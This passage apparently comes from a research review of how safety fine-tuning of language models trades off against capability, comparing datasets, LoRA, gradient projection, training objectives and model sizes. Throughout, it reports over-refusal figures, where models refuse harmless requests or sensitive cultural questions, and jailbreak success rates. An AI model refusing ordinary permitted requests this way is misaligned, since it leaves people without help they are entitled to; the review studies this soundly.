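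Zhang and colleagues found that the type of safe response had little effect on usefulness, but they measured usefulness by overlap with reference answers, which is weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. On Llama, over-refusal was also about the same with natural responses as with fixed refusals, unlike in *Refuse without Refusal*. That paper's stricter scoring may explain some of the disagreement, since a model can answer a harmless question and still add a disclaimer.

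OpenAI taught GPT-5 to give partial answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, report that OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a fireworks compound at a distance, but refused when a user asked for the same information more bluntly. When a model is trained only to comply fully or refuse, its response depends heavily on how the user words the request.

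In the new method, the SFT examples show three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests fully, gives only general guidance where details could be dangerous, and otherwise declines with a reason and a safer alternative. To create the examples, a reasoning model reads each request together with the safety policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model removes the unsafe answers, and training then uses the request without the policy. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

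r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A curt refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2, while safe general advice with h = 0.7 would earn 0.7. Helpfulness includes useful alternatives, so the model can earn a high reward even when it has to decline.

Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained with this method and the other with refusal training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. The new method changed both the SFT examples and the reward, so the comparison does not show the effect of the new SFT responses alone.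 Helpfulness was graded on answers to safety-related prompts, so the improvement concerns over-refusal and evasive answers more than lost knowledge or reasoning.

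## How training settings change the cost

Most experiments on safety data change the dataset and keep the number of epochs and the batch size fixed, so a larger dataset also means more training updates. With five epochs and batches of 64, 1,000 safety examples give about 78 updates and 10,000 give about 781. If the model trained on 10,000 examples loses more capability, the cause could be the extra examples or the roughly 700 extra updates.

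Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, used DPO to train a small Qwen2.5 chat model on between 100 and 63,094 pairs of responses. They found that attacks succeeded less often as the number of pairs grew, but they note that the larger sets generally took more updates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of data quantity. With two epochs and batches of 256, the full set gives about 493 updates. A set of 100 pairs does not fill a single batch and gives about two updates, which is too few to change a model much, whatever the data contain.

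One easy remedy is to save the model at regular intervals and compare runs on different datasets after the same number of updates. The comparison is only approximate because most recipes lower the learning rate during training, so update 78 of a long run uses a higher rate than update 78 of a short one.

### The learning rate

In its simplest form, an update is

θ ← θ − η · g

where θ stands for the model's weights, g is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate. For small steps, doubling η does about as much as doubling the number of updates. Two experiments on the same data can therefore train a model by very different amounts.

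In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning for specialized domains. A smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss of general capability, though it did not always eliminate it, and the models still learned the new domain about as well. They also tried LoRA, weight averaging and their own method, which gives some tokens less weight in the training loss. Their method did best, but none eliminated the trade-off.

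Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show how easily a developer can choose the wrong settings. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to use software tools, with several combinations of learning rate and batch size. One combination had a high rate and large batches, and another had a lower rate and smaller batches. The second model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on a set of general tests. A developer who looked only at the tool-use score would have picked the first. Joshi and colleagues recommend choosing the settings with the highest value of

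U = gain on the new task + change in earlier capabilities

A model that gains 20 points and loses 10 scores 10, while one that gains 19 and loses 1 scores 18.

The gentler settings also involved more updates, because every run lasted two epochs and smaller batches split the data into more updates. The number of updates alone is therefore a poor measure of damage, since many small updates can do less harm than a few large ones.

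Joshi and colleagues found that SFT with well-chosen settings was competitive with a form of on-policy self-distillation, the family of methods that includes OPSA. Some of the advantage on-policy methods have shown over SFT may therefore come from poorly chosen SFT settings. However, Joshi and colleagues used science, tool use and law as the new tasks, and counted refusal of harmful requests among the abilities to preserve. For safety data, the evidence on learning rates is mostly indirect. It includes the very different losses researchers found with STAR-1, and the much higher over-refusal Li and colleagues found at ten times their usual learning rate.

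### Low-rank adaptation

LoRA restricts which changes an update can make. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The number r is the rank, and α sets the scale. Training changes only A and B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8, A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

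For an input x, the update changes the layer's output in proportion to B·A·x. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank 1, the update depends on only one feature of the input and can shift the output along only one direction. Ideally, that feature is how harmful a request looks, so the update barely changes the output for a mathematics problem.

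Mou and colleagues compared LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning on about 4,000 safety examples and no general data. The table shows attack success rates on WildJailbreak after training and the percentage-point change in two capability scores from the original model.

| Model | Attacks, full | Attacks, LoRA | MMLU, full | MMLU, LoRA | MATH-500, full | MATH-500, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
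| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.05 | 7.80 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −10.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.45 | −45.1 | −1.0 | −13.2 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 7.15 | −50.6 | −3.5 | −9.6 | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.10 | 6.10 | −30.3 | −2.2 | −15.4 | −3.8 |

With LoRA, Qwen2.5 7B still scored 70.2% on MATH-500. All four LoRA models also resisted these attacks better than the same models did after full-parameter training on the mix with 12,000 general examples. For these models, switching to LoRA did more to protect safety and capability together than adding general data did.

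The comparison between LoRA and full-parameter training isn't quite fair, since Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full-parameter training. These rates aren't directly comparable, because LoRA updates the small matrices A and B, while full-parameter training updates the weight matrix W itself. A better comparison would tune each method separately and then match the models on safety. Qwen2.5 7B was less safe with LoRA, and stopping its full-parameter run earlier might have given a similar balance of safety and mathematical ability. Llama's results are harder to explain this way, because its attack success rates under the two methods were within half a point of each other, yet its MATH-500 scores differed by 13 points.

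### Why LoRA might protect capability

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA places the safety update in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the directions the model already uses. To test this, they used singular value decomposition to find the eight input directions that the original matrix amplifies most and the eight that the update amplifies most. They then measured the largest overlap between any direction in one set and any in the other, on a scale from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical directions. The largest overlap was typically below 0.1 for LoRA updates and above 0.4 for full-parameter updates.

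The low score for LoRA is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama's internal state has 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles. The largest overlap between two random sets of eight directions would be around 0.04, so a score below 0.1 is not far from what an arbitrary update would get. The test also covers only the original matrix's top eight directions, although the matrix acts on thousands of others. The high score for full-parameter training is more informative because chance cannot explain it.

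Two further measurements fit the explanation better. LoRA changed the weights more than full-parameter training did in most layers, but it changed the model's internal state less on harmless requests and more on disguised harmful ones. When Mou and colleagues trained LoRA updates on finance and programming data, the updates overlapped more with the original model's main directions and damaged general capability more than those trained on safety data. This is a correlation across only three kinds of data. A causal test would constrain a full-parameter update to avoid those directions and check whether the model keeps its general capability.

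In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three R1-distilled models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, the dataset that caused large capability losses in Huang and colleagues' experiments. LoRA at rank 1 made the models about as safe as full-parameter training did and kept their mathematics, science and programming scores close to the originals, with slight drops in a few cases. The LoRA runs lasted ten epochs and the full-parameter runs five, so shorter training cannot explain LoRA's smaller capability loss. They also plotted safety against reasoning after every epoch, so the comparison depends less on when training stopped. Their safety tests used only plain harmful requests.

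LoRA did not work as well when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. They explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the damage to an existing capability is at most proportional to

(r − r_s) / D

where r_s is the rank that the safety task needs and D measures how many directions the capability is spread over. On this account, LoRA protects reasoning because reasoning uses many directions, and it protects simple instruction following less well. But the chat models in the experiments by Mou and colleagues were not reasoning models either, and LoRA protected them. The small size of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct may matter more than the kind of capability. The theory also assumes that the two tasks depend on directions at right angles to each other, so it cannot show that safety and reasoning really do.

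### When capability survives because nothing changed

Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. The model's average reasoning score barely changed, from 57.8% to 58.0%, but its share of safe responses also stayed at 38.3%. The result therefore doesn't show that QLoRA can make a model safer without weakening its reasoning.

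The QLoRA model trained on the original DirectRefusal responses matched the untrained model to the decimal on all three safety tests, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. A technical fault, such as testing the model without its trained update, seems more likely than a real failure to learn, because fifteen epochs of training would normally change at least a few answers. The settings were strong enough to have an effect, since using them with the rewritten version of DirectRefusal raised safe responses to 98.7%, with a reasoning score of 59.2%. Full-parameter training on the original responses had also made the model very safe.

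On the data with rewritten responses, QLoRA training gave a reasoning score about ten points higher than full-parameter training, which gave 48.7%. The QLoRA run also used a learning rate one fifth as high, so either change could account for the difference.

### Removing the conflicting part of an update

A developer can also try to protect capability within each update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, introduced a method called OGPSA, which uses a small amount of general data without training on it. They calculate the gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. Each gradient is a direction in which a change in the weights would affect that ability. They then remove from the safety gradient g whatever lies along those directions:

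g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are the general directions, adjusted to be perpendicular and have length 1. If g is (3, 4) and the only general direction is (1, 0), then g′ is (0, 4). A small step along g′ leaves the general loss almost unchanged. Larger steps can still raise it, and the directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them every 30 updates during SFT.

Sun and colleagues compared this with other remedies, using 10,000 safety examples. One baseline added 10,000 general examples, and another averaged the weights from before and after training. The table shows their SFT results for the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B. StrongREJECT is a 0-to-100 score for the safety of responses to disguised requests, WildChat is the percentage of toxic prompts refused, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

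| Training | StrongREJECT | WildChat, refused | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Safety data only | 90.5 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| With general data | 70.4 | 26.6 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| Weight averaging | 66.7 | 45.6 | 72.6 | 61.7 |
| LoRA | 95.5 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 51.4 |
| OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 | 63.0 |

OGPSA kept most of the safety gain and lost little on either capability test. It helped less on Llama 3.1 8B, where the IFEval score fell from 67.3% to 60.3% with OGPSA and to 57.1% with ordinary SFT. Sun and colleagues did not report how often any of these models refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

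Adding general data gave the worst results. The model became much less safe than with safety data alone, and it also scored lower on both MMLU and IFEval. Half of the examples in the mix were general, but the safety data made up only about 16% of the tokens (about 4 million of 25 million). The mixed run also had twice as many updates. The lower capability scores suggest that the general examples themselves did some damage, which might also explain why Qwen2.5 7B got worse at mathematics in the experiments on mixing.

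OGPSA's results still depend on which general data it uses. In a test with DPO, ordinary training lowered the share of correct answers to short factual questions from 3.3% to 1.6%. With projection, the share was 1.9% using only the helpfulness examples and 3.2% using only the truthfulness examples. A developer who wants to preserve mathematics would need to include mathematics in the reference examples. The method took about 60% longer than ordinary SFT, but less time than training on the mix.

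Weight averaging was the best remedy in the 2023 experiments by Lin, Lin and colleagues, but here it mostly moved the model halfway back to its state before safety training, losing about half of the safety gain. The averaged model's StrongREJECT score was 66.7, close to the midpoint of 67.7 between the original and safety-trained models, and its IFEval score was only about a point above the IFEval midpoint. The method takes little compute and is easy to adjust.

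Sun and colleagues' LoRA result conflicts with those of Mou and colleagues. LoRA lowered the IFEval score by 13 points, almost twice as much as full-parameter training did, and the same happened on Llama. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA, ten times the rate Mou and colleagues used. That is a likely cause, because LoRA limits the form of an update but not its size, although the two groups also used different safety data and tests.

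A low learning rate does not guarantee a small drop in general capability. Two groups trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with full-parameter SFT for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.000001. MMLU scores fell by one point in one experiment and by 45 in the other, which used the smaller dataset. The content of the data probably explains much of this gap, since Mou and colleagues, who saw the larger drop, trained only on disguised harmful requests and their model often refused harmless ones.

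### Different training objectives

The loss function can matter too. Mou and colleagues tried full-parameter DPO on the same safety data. It lowered Qwen2.5 7B's MATH-500 score by about five points, compared with eleven for SFT, but 16% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded. DPO hurt Mistral 7B more than SFT did, reducing its HumanEval score from 40.2% to 21.7%. The DPO runs lasted one epoch and the SFT runs three, so the smaller drop on Qwen may come from shorter training.

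Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, controlled the other settings more carefully. They used the same LoRA setup and optimizer to compare six objectives, including SFT, DPO and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss). But they studied the reverse problem by training safe chat models on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics, and measuring how much safety the models lost.

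The training objectives gave similar attack success rates at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. From about 200,000 tokens, the rates diverged, rising fastest with SFT and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and answered 60.0% of GSM8K problems correctly. With inoculation prompting, the figures were 9.3% and 73.5%. In this method, some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behavior so that the model learns to show it only on request.

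The objectives differ less clearly when results are averaged over all amounts of training. On GSM8K, SFT had the second-lowest attack success rate of the six objectives, at 8.5%, and the objective that penalizes moving away from the original model had the highest, at 11.5%. On the other three datasets, the objectives differed by less than the margin of error. DPO and ORPO also trained on unsafe responses marked as worse, which SFT didn't use. The experiment is a reason to test objectives at more than one amount of training, but it can't show which objective would best preserve capability during safety training.

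### Which claims about data hold up

Claims about the content of safety data have the strongest support, because several experiments changed the content while keeping the number of examples fixed. Li and colleagues varied the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, *WildTeaming at Scale* varied the disguised requests, and Jiang and colleagues varied the responses. Each comparison used one set of training settings, so the direction of an effect is more likely than its size to hold under other settings.

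Claims about the effect of the amount of safety data are weaker. The flat capability scores that Bianchi and colleagues found still count as evidence, at least for LoRA and a small share of safety data, because their number of updates barely changed. Xie and colleagues and Tan and colleagues reported large losses from more data, but the number of updates grew with the dataset in their experiments, so the extra updates could have caused the losses.

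How much general data a model needs depends heavily on the training method. In the experiments with safety data alone, full-parameter training severely lowered a model's MMLU score, but LoRA avoided nearly all of that loss on the same examples. A recommended share of general data is therefore of little use unless the training method and learning rate are also given.

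## Whether the cost shrinks as models grow

Most experiments on safety data have used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which take relatively little compute to train. The results may not carry over to larger models, which might need a smaller share of safety data to become equally safe, or might lose less capability when trained on the same data. Either could be true without the other. For example, a model that learns to refuse from very few examples could still lose a lot of capability from each one.

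### The safety share a model needs

While developing Llama 3 in 2024, Meta fine-tuned 8B and 70B models on many mixes of helpfulness and safety data. It measured how often each model broke the safety policy and how often it refused harmless requests. The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the 70B model. The 70B model was also better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones, so it could reach a given level of safety while refusing fewer harmless requests.

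Meta reported the direction of this effect but gave no percentages to show its size. It also compared the different mixes only on safety and refusals, without reporting knowledge or reasoning scores.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports results for preference models, which score responses during human-feedback training. Larger preference models judged both helpfulness and harmlessness more accurately, and the mix of the two kinds of training data affected their accuracy much less. Preference models don't write responses or refuse requests, so this is only indirect evidence about chat models.

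*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models, from 2B to 70B parameters, on the same 1,800 general examples and 200 refusals. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family. The harmful prompts come from XSTest, and the harmless ones from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Family | Sizes | Harmful prompts answered (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
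|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2B, 7B | 10, 2 | 32, 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 17, 4 | 29, 36 |
| Llama 1 | 7B, 13B | 1, 0 | 52, 74 |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 70B | 2, 0 | 26, 54 |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | 2, 1 | 57, 67 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 1, 0 | 47, 71 |
| Falcon | 7B, 40B | 5, 1 | 39, 75 |

In every family, the larger model answered fewer harmful prompts and refused more harmless ones. Most of the differences on harmful prompts are tiny, because even the small models answered few of them, but the differences on harmless prompts are often large. The larger models seem to have learned more from the same 200 refusals, including to refuse requests they should have answered.

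This fits Meta's finding that larger models need a smaller safety share, but seems to conflict with the finding that larger models over-refuse less. The data may explain the conflict. Meta's mixes included borderline prompts with helpful answers, whereas Si and colleagues' safety examples were all refusals. A larger model may be better at learning to tell harmful prompts from benign lookalikes when the data contains both, and may refuse more when it does not. Nobody has tested this by training models of several sizes with and without benign lookalikes.

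Si and colleagues also trained each model on refusals that begin with a short rationale, and concluded that larger models over-refuse less after this kind of training. Their results on XSTest partly support this, but on OR-Bench the largest model in every family still refused more harmless prompts than the smallest, even when GPT-4 had written the rationales.

The experiment cannot show how capability loss changes with model size. The researchers tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K and a set of science questions after training, but they did not train any model on the general data alone, so the scores have no baseline.

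### Training until the model is safe enough

Instead of fixing the data, a researcher can fix the level of safety and count how much training each model needs to reach it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, did this for models from 0.5B to 72B in the Qwen2.5 family, and registered the analysis plan before seeing the results. The study describes the effort B as a power of the number of weights N:

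B = a · N^α

If B is the number of training examples and α is negative, larger models need fewer of them.

One test used multiple-choice questions about dispositions, such as whether the model would accept the chance to run a small country. For a target of at most 5% risky answers, α was −0.52. The largest model has 144 times as many weights as the smallest, and 144 to the power of −0.52 is about 0.08, so the fitted curve implies that the largest model needed about a thirteenth as many examples. Each example takes more compute in a larger model, so the total compute still rose about elevenfold.

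On a test of truthfulness, α was −1.05, but much of the larger models' advantage came from starting closer to the target. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, while the target was 10%. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its initial error rate, α rose to about −0.43, with a wide margin of error. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user's stated opinion, Canale could not establish whether effort grew more slowly than model size.

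None of these corrections taught a model to refuse harmful requests. Canale considered a test with disguised harmful requests but dropped it before registering the study. The results show that larger models need fewer examples to correct some behaviors, but whether this holds for refusals is untested. Most of the larger models' advantage also depended on including the smallest models in the comparison. In a second family, Qwen3, leaving out the 0.6B model reduced the disposition result to a fall of only about 0.15 in the exponent, close to no change with size.

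The study's one direct result on capability is that, among the Qwen2.5 models, only the 0.5B model lost more than two points of accuracy on 500 MMLU questions. A model counted as corrected only if it stayed within that limit. The result is consistent with smaller models losing more capability. But training stopped once a model reached its target, so the larger models usually trained for fewer updates and had less opportunity to lose capability. All the runs also used a form of LoRA, which often protects capability at any model size.

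### Early claims about capability

The idea that only small models suffer an alignment tax goes back to experiments with human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes "severe" taxes for smaller models, whose scores fell on a wide variety of tests. The 13B and 52B models scored higher than before on tests without solved examples in the prompt, and the same as before on tests with them.

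This difference between the two kinds of test suggests that the larger models gained little knowledge. They may instead have become better at working out what a question asked for, which solved examples would have shown them anyway. As with InstructGPT, the result includes the gain from learning to follow instructions, which could hide any harm from the safety data.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* had earlier found a similar pattern without feedback training. A prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant lowered small models' scores on one set of tests but raised the scores of 13B and 52B models. But on Lambada, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, the prompt caused a small loss that did not clearly depend on size.

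### The same refusals at 7B and 32B

Xie and colleagues provide a more direct comparison for supervised safety training. They trained s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, two reasoning models built in the same way, on the thousand examples in DirectRefusal. They also trained each model on a version of the data that the same model had rephrased. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the three tests used for both models.

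| Model | Safety data | GPQA | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 67.4 |
| | Original | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 20.9 |
| | Rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-32B | None | 60.1 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 82.3 |
| | Original | 35.4 | 74.4 | 58.1 | 56.0 |
| | Rewritten | 47.0 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 73.4 |

With the original data, the small model lost about 47 points and the large one about 26. After training, 99.5% of the small model's responses and 97.0% of the large model's were safe, so ineffective safety training does not explain the large model's smaller loss.

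Most of the gap comes from MATH-500, where the small model lost 71 points and the large model lost 18. On GPQA, the large model lost more, 25 points compared with the small model's 14. Guessing gives 25% on GPQA's four-option questions, so the small model could not have dropped much further. It lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing, while the large model lost about 70%.

With the rewritten data, the difference between the sizes almost disappears. The small model lost 9.2 points and the large one 8.8. Larger size may therefore protect a model only against data as damaging as the original DirectRefusal.

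Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Only a third or fourth size would show whether the loss keeps shrinking, levels off or varies without a pattern. Each figure also comes from a single training run. When Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on the same dataset, it lost an average of 33 points on GPQA and MATH-500, compared with 21 here. The 7B model lost an average of 43 points on those two tests, so using Huang and colleagues' result for the 32B model would cut the apparent benefit of size by more than half.

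### Five reasoning models

Fu and colleagues tested more model sizes, and their Qwen3 results are the best evidence that larger models lose less capability. The table shows the average change in points on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA after training with SafeChain's outside responses, ThinkSafe's self-written responses, and OPSA.

| Model | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −11.0 | −9.3 | −5.8 |
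| Qwen3-1.7B | −6.2 | −4.7 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | −2.6 | −3.5 | −0.4 |
| R1-distilled 8B | −3.1 | −2.9 | −0.6 |

These averages leave out two programming tests, whose scores may be distorted by a penalty on repeated words. With SafeChain, Qwen3-8B gained almost ten points on HumanEval, enough to turn its overall loss into a slight gain if the programming tests were counted.

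In the Qwen3 family, the loss shrank with size under all three methods. The two R1-distilled models show no such pattern, but they are a weaker test of size because DeepSeek built the smaller one from a Qwen model and the larger one from a Llama model.

The Qwen3 trend depends partly on measuring losses in percentage points. Qwen3-8B started at 97.0% on MATH-500, and a model that good can get somewhat worse and still solve nearly every problem. SafeChain training lowered its score by 1.3 points, compared with 14.3 for the 0.6B model, an elevenfold difference. Wrong answers increased by 43% for the 8B model (from 3.0% to 4.3%) and by 59% for the 0.6B model (from 24.3% to 38.6%), a much smaller difference. Harder problems, on which the large model also starts with a middling score, would give a fairer comparison.

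The training also affected the models' safety differently. SafeChain reduced the small model's average rate of harmful answers from 66% to 47%, but raised Qwen3-8B's from 27% to 34%. A small loss of capability is less impressive when the training also makes the model less safe. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers to 1%, with a capability loss of 1.6 points. However, each model wrote its own ThinkSafe responses, so the larger model probably had better training data as well as more weights.

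Other experiments show no steady benefit from size. Mou and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on safety data alone, and the 14B model had larger losses on both MMLU and MATH-500. *STAR-1* trained five R1-distilled models and found the biggest loss at 7B rather than at the smallest size, 1.5B.

All these comparisons are harder to interpret because researchers often use the same learning rate for every model size, although the best rate can differ between small and large models. A large drop in capability at one size may then mean only that the rate was too high for that model.

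### Excess refusals across 17 models

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, found almost no relation between model size and a different side effect of safety training, the suppression of cultural knowledge. They asked 26 models survey questions about life and values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Some questions were harmless, such as how important family is. Another 29 concerned topics that safety training often targets, such as religious tolerance and domestic violence.

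They call the difference in refusal rates between these two groups the "safety tax". The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. This measures refusals rather than lost ability, and the models often seemed able to give a reasonable answer when they refused.

Across 17 safety-trained models with published sizes, the rank correlation between size and this tax was 0.169, with a p-value of 0.517. The researchers conclude that the training recipe, not size, drives the refusals. The evidence for ruling out size is weak, because with only 17 models the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.6. The models also came from different developers and had different training data, which could easily hide an effect of size within a single model family.

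The evidence about training is stronger because it comes from comparing stages of the same model. The 32B version of the open model OLMo 3 refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final reinforcement learning stage. Zahraei and colleagues found that refusals also rose across stages in the 7B OLMo model and in Tulu 3, another open model family. A developer who compares a small model after SFT with a large one after all three stages could therefore mistake the effect of extra training for an effect of size.

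### How far the experiments reach

Published tests of reasoning before and after supervised refusal training mostly stop at 32B. Xie and colleagues ran most of their analyses at 7B and note that models of 70B or more still need testing. The existing experiments at about 70B don't settle the question, because Meta reported no capability scores for its different data mixes, Si and colleagues had no baseline without safety data, and Canale corrected other behaviors rather than teaching refusal.

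Extending the small-model results to much larger models is therefore a guess, even where the trend looks smooth. Canale argues that if the total effort is a sum of several power laws, the one with the largest exponent eventually dominates, so a curve fitted to small models will underestimate the effort at large sizes. In the disposition test, the advantage of size appeared to weaken toward 72B, although the estimates there are imprecise.

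A better experiment would train at least four sizes of one model family on the same safety examples, including benign lookalikes, and tune the learning rate for each size. It would save each model at several points in training, so that researchers could compare capability at equal safety as well as after equal training. Each size would also need a control run on the general data alone. This need not be expensive with LoRA. Canale spent about $360 on computing for the whole project, including the 72B runs. Full-parameter training would cost considerably more, but the largest capability losses have appeared there.

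## How to test whether capability was lost

Comparisons between datasets, training methods and model sizes depend on the tests used to measure capability, and researchers have chosen very different ones. Some use questions with fixed answers, others use mathematics, programming or open-ended conversation, and few use all four. *PsychoSafe* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a model to refuse with more psychological care and checks for lost capability with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. The model's MMLU score fell by about four points, a loss the researchers thought was justified by the better refusals.

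The table lists the main capability tests in seven studies. A dash means that a study had no test of that kind among them.

| Study | Fixed answers | Mathematics | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | BoolQ, PIQA, OpenBookQA | – | – | AlpacaEval |
| Mou and colleagues | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
| Huang and colleagues | GPQA | AIME24, MATH-500 | – | – |
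| Jiang and colleagues | – | AIME24, MATH-500 | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench | – |
| Xie and colleagues | GPQA, MMLU-Pro | GSM8K, MATH-500 | – | – |
| Fu and colleagues | GPQA | GSM8K, MATH-500 | HumanEval and one other | – |
| *PsychoSafe* | MMLU, HellaSwag | – | – | – |

Developers can reach opposite conclusions about whether training reduced a model's capability, depending on which test they use. When Mou and colleagues trained all the weights of Mistral 7B on safety data alone, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56.81% to 6.25%. But its score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell by only about two of 164 tasks.

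One of their DPO runs shows an even sharper contrast. After training on safety data alone, Llama 3.1 8B still scored 45.8% on MATH-500 and lost only about one point on HumanEval, but its MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 11.8%. It is unlikely that the model forgot most of what it knew about MMLU's 57 subjects yet could still solve as many competition math problems as before.

### Refusals, formats and cut-off reasoning

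Mou and colleagues asked for a single letter on each MMLU question and counted a response as correct only if its final answer started with the right one. Under a rule like this,

score = u · a

where u is the share of responses with a usable answer and a is the accuracy among those. Refusals lower u, and so do answers in the wrong form, such as a full sentence where the scorer expects a letter. If Mistral was only guessing, a quarter of its responses were usable (6.25/25). If its accuracy had stayed at 56.81%, a usable share of 11% would explain the entire fall. The score is therefore compatible with anything from complete ignorance to no lost knowledge at all.

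Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.48% to 9.34% after fine-tuning on safety data alone but rose to 63.41% when general data was included, probably because the general examples gave it practice with the question format. Li and colleagues measured 68.4% for the same chat model before safety training, so the scoring behind the 54.48% figure may already have missed many correct answers, although a different prompt could also explain the gap.

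Refusals can lower test scores even without new fine-tuning. *SafeLawBench* (2025), a multiple-choice test of safety from a legal perspective, found that several chat models refused to answer some of its questions. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score, and the researchers think this may simply be because the model refused less often.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes training models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they cannot answer. Training on harmful requests first substantially lowered general capability and knowledge scores, while the opposite order preserved them. Both orders used the same data, so its content cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that training on harmful requests first suppressed responses of all kinds. The scores alone do not prove this, because the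 order could also affect how much a model forgets.

Reasoning models can also lose points by running out of tokens before they answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens in published evaluations. s1.1-7B's developers allowed 32,768, more than six times the limit that Xie and colleagues set for the same model. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a stricter limit of 3,072 tokens lowered a starting model's accuracy on competition problems from about 66% to 57%, with no change to its weights. The models' ranking stayed the same in that experiment, but it could change if safety training lengthens a model's reasoning.

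Similar errors can distort safety scores. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models on harmless tasks, two of which required one-word or one-letter answers. Some of the models then answered harmful requests in the same format. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder, and a safety classifier labeled the reply unsafe. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and the classifier wrongly counted this as a loss of safety.

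Developers can avoid most of these errors by reporting correct answers, wrong answers, refusals, unreadable answers and cut-off responses separately. They can then rerun the test with a higher token limit, solved examples in the prompt and a more forgiving rule for finding the answer. Accuracy among usable answers should not replace the raw score, because a model may refuse or fail to finish the hardest questions.

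### Answers that a model withholds

Zahraei and colleagues tested whether a model that refuses a question still has a good answer to it. Their survey questions ask for a choice on a scale. Whenever a model refused, they took its probabilities for the first token of the response, kept only those for valid choices, and rescaled them to add up to 1. The average choice, weighted by these probabilities, is the model's expected answer. They scored it as

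1 − |expected answer − average human answer| / length of the scale

For example, on a scale from 1 to 4, an expected answer of 2.8 and a human average of 2.2 give a score of 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8.

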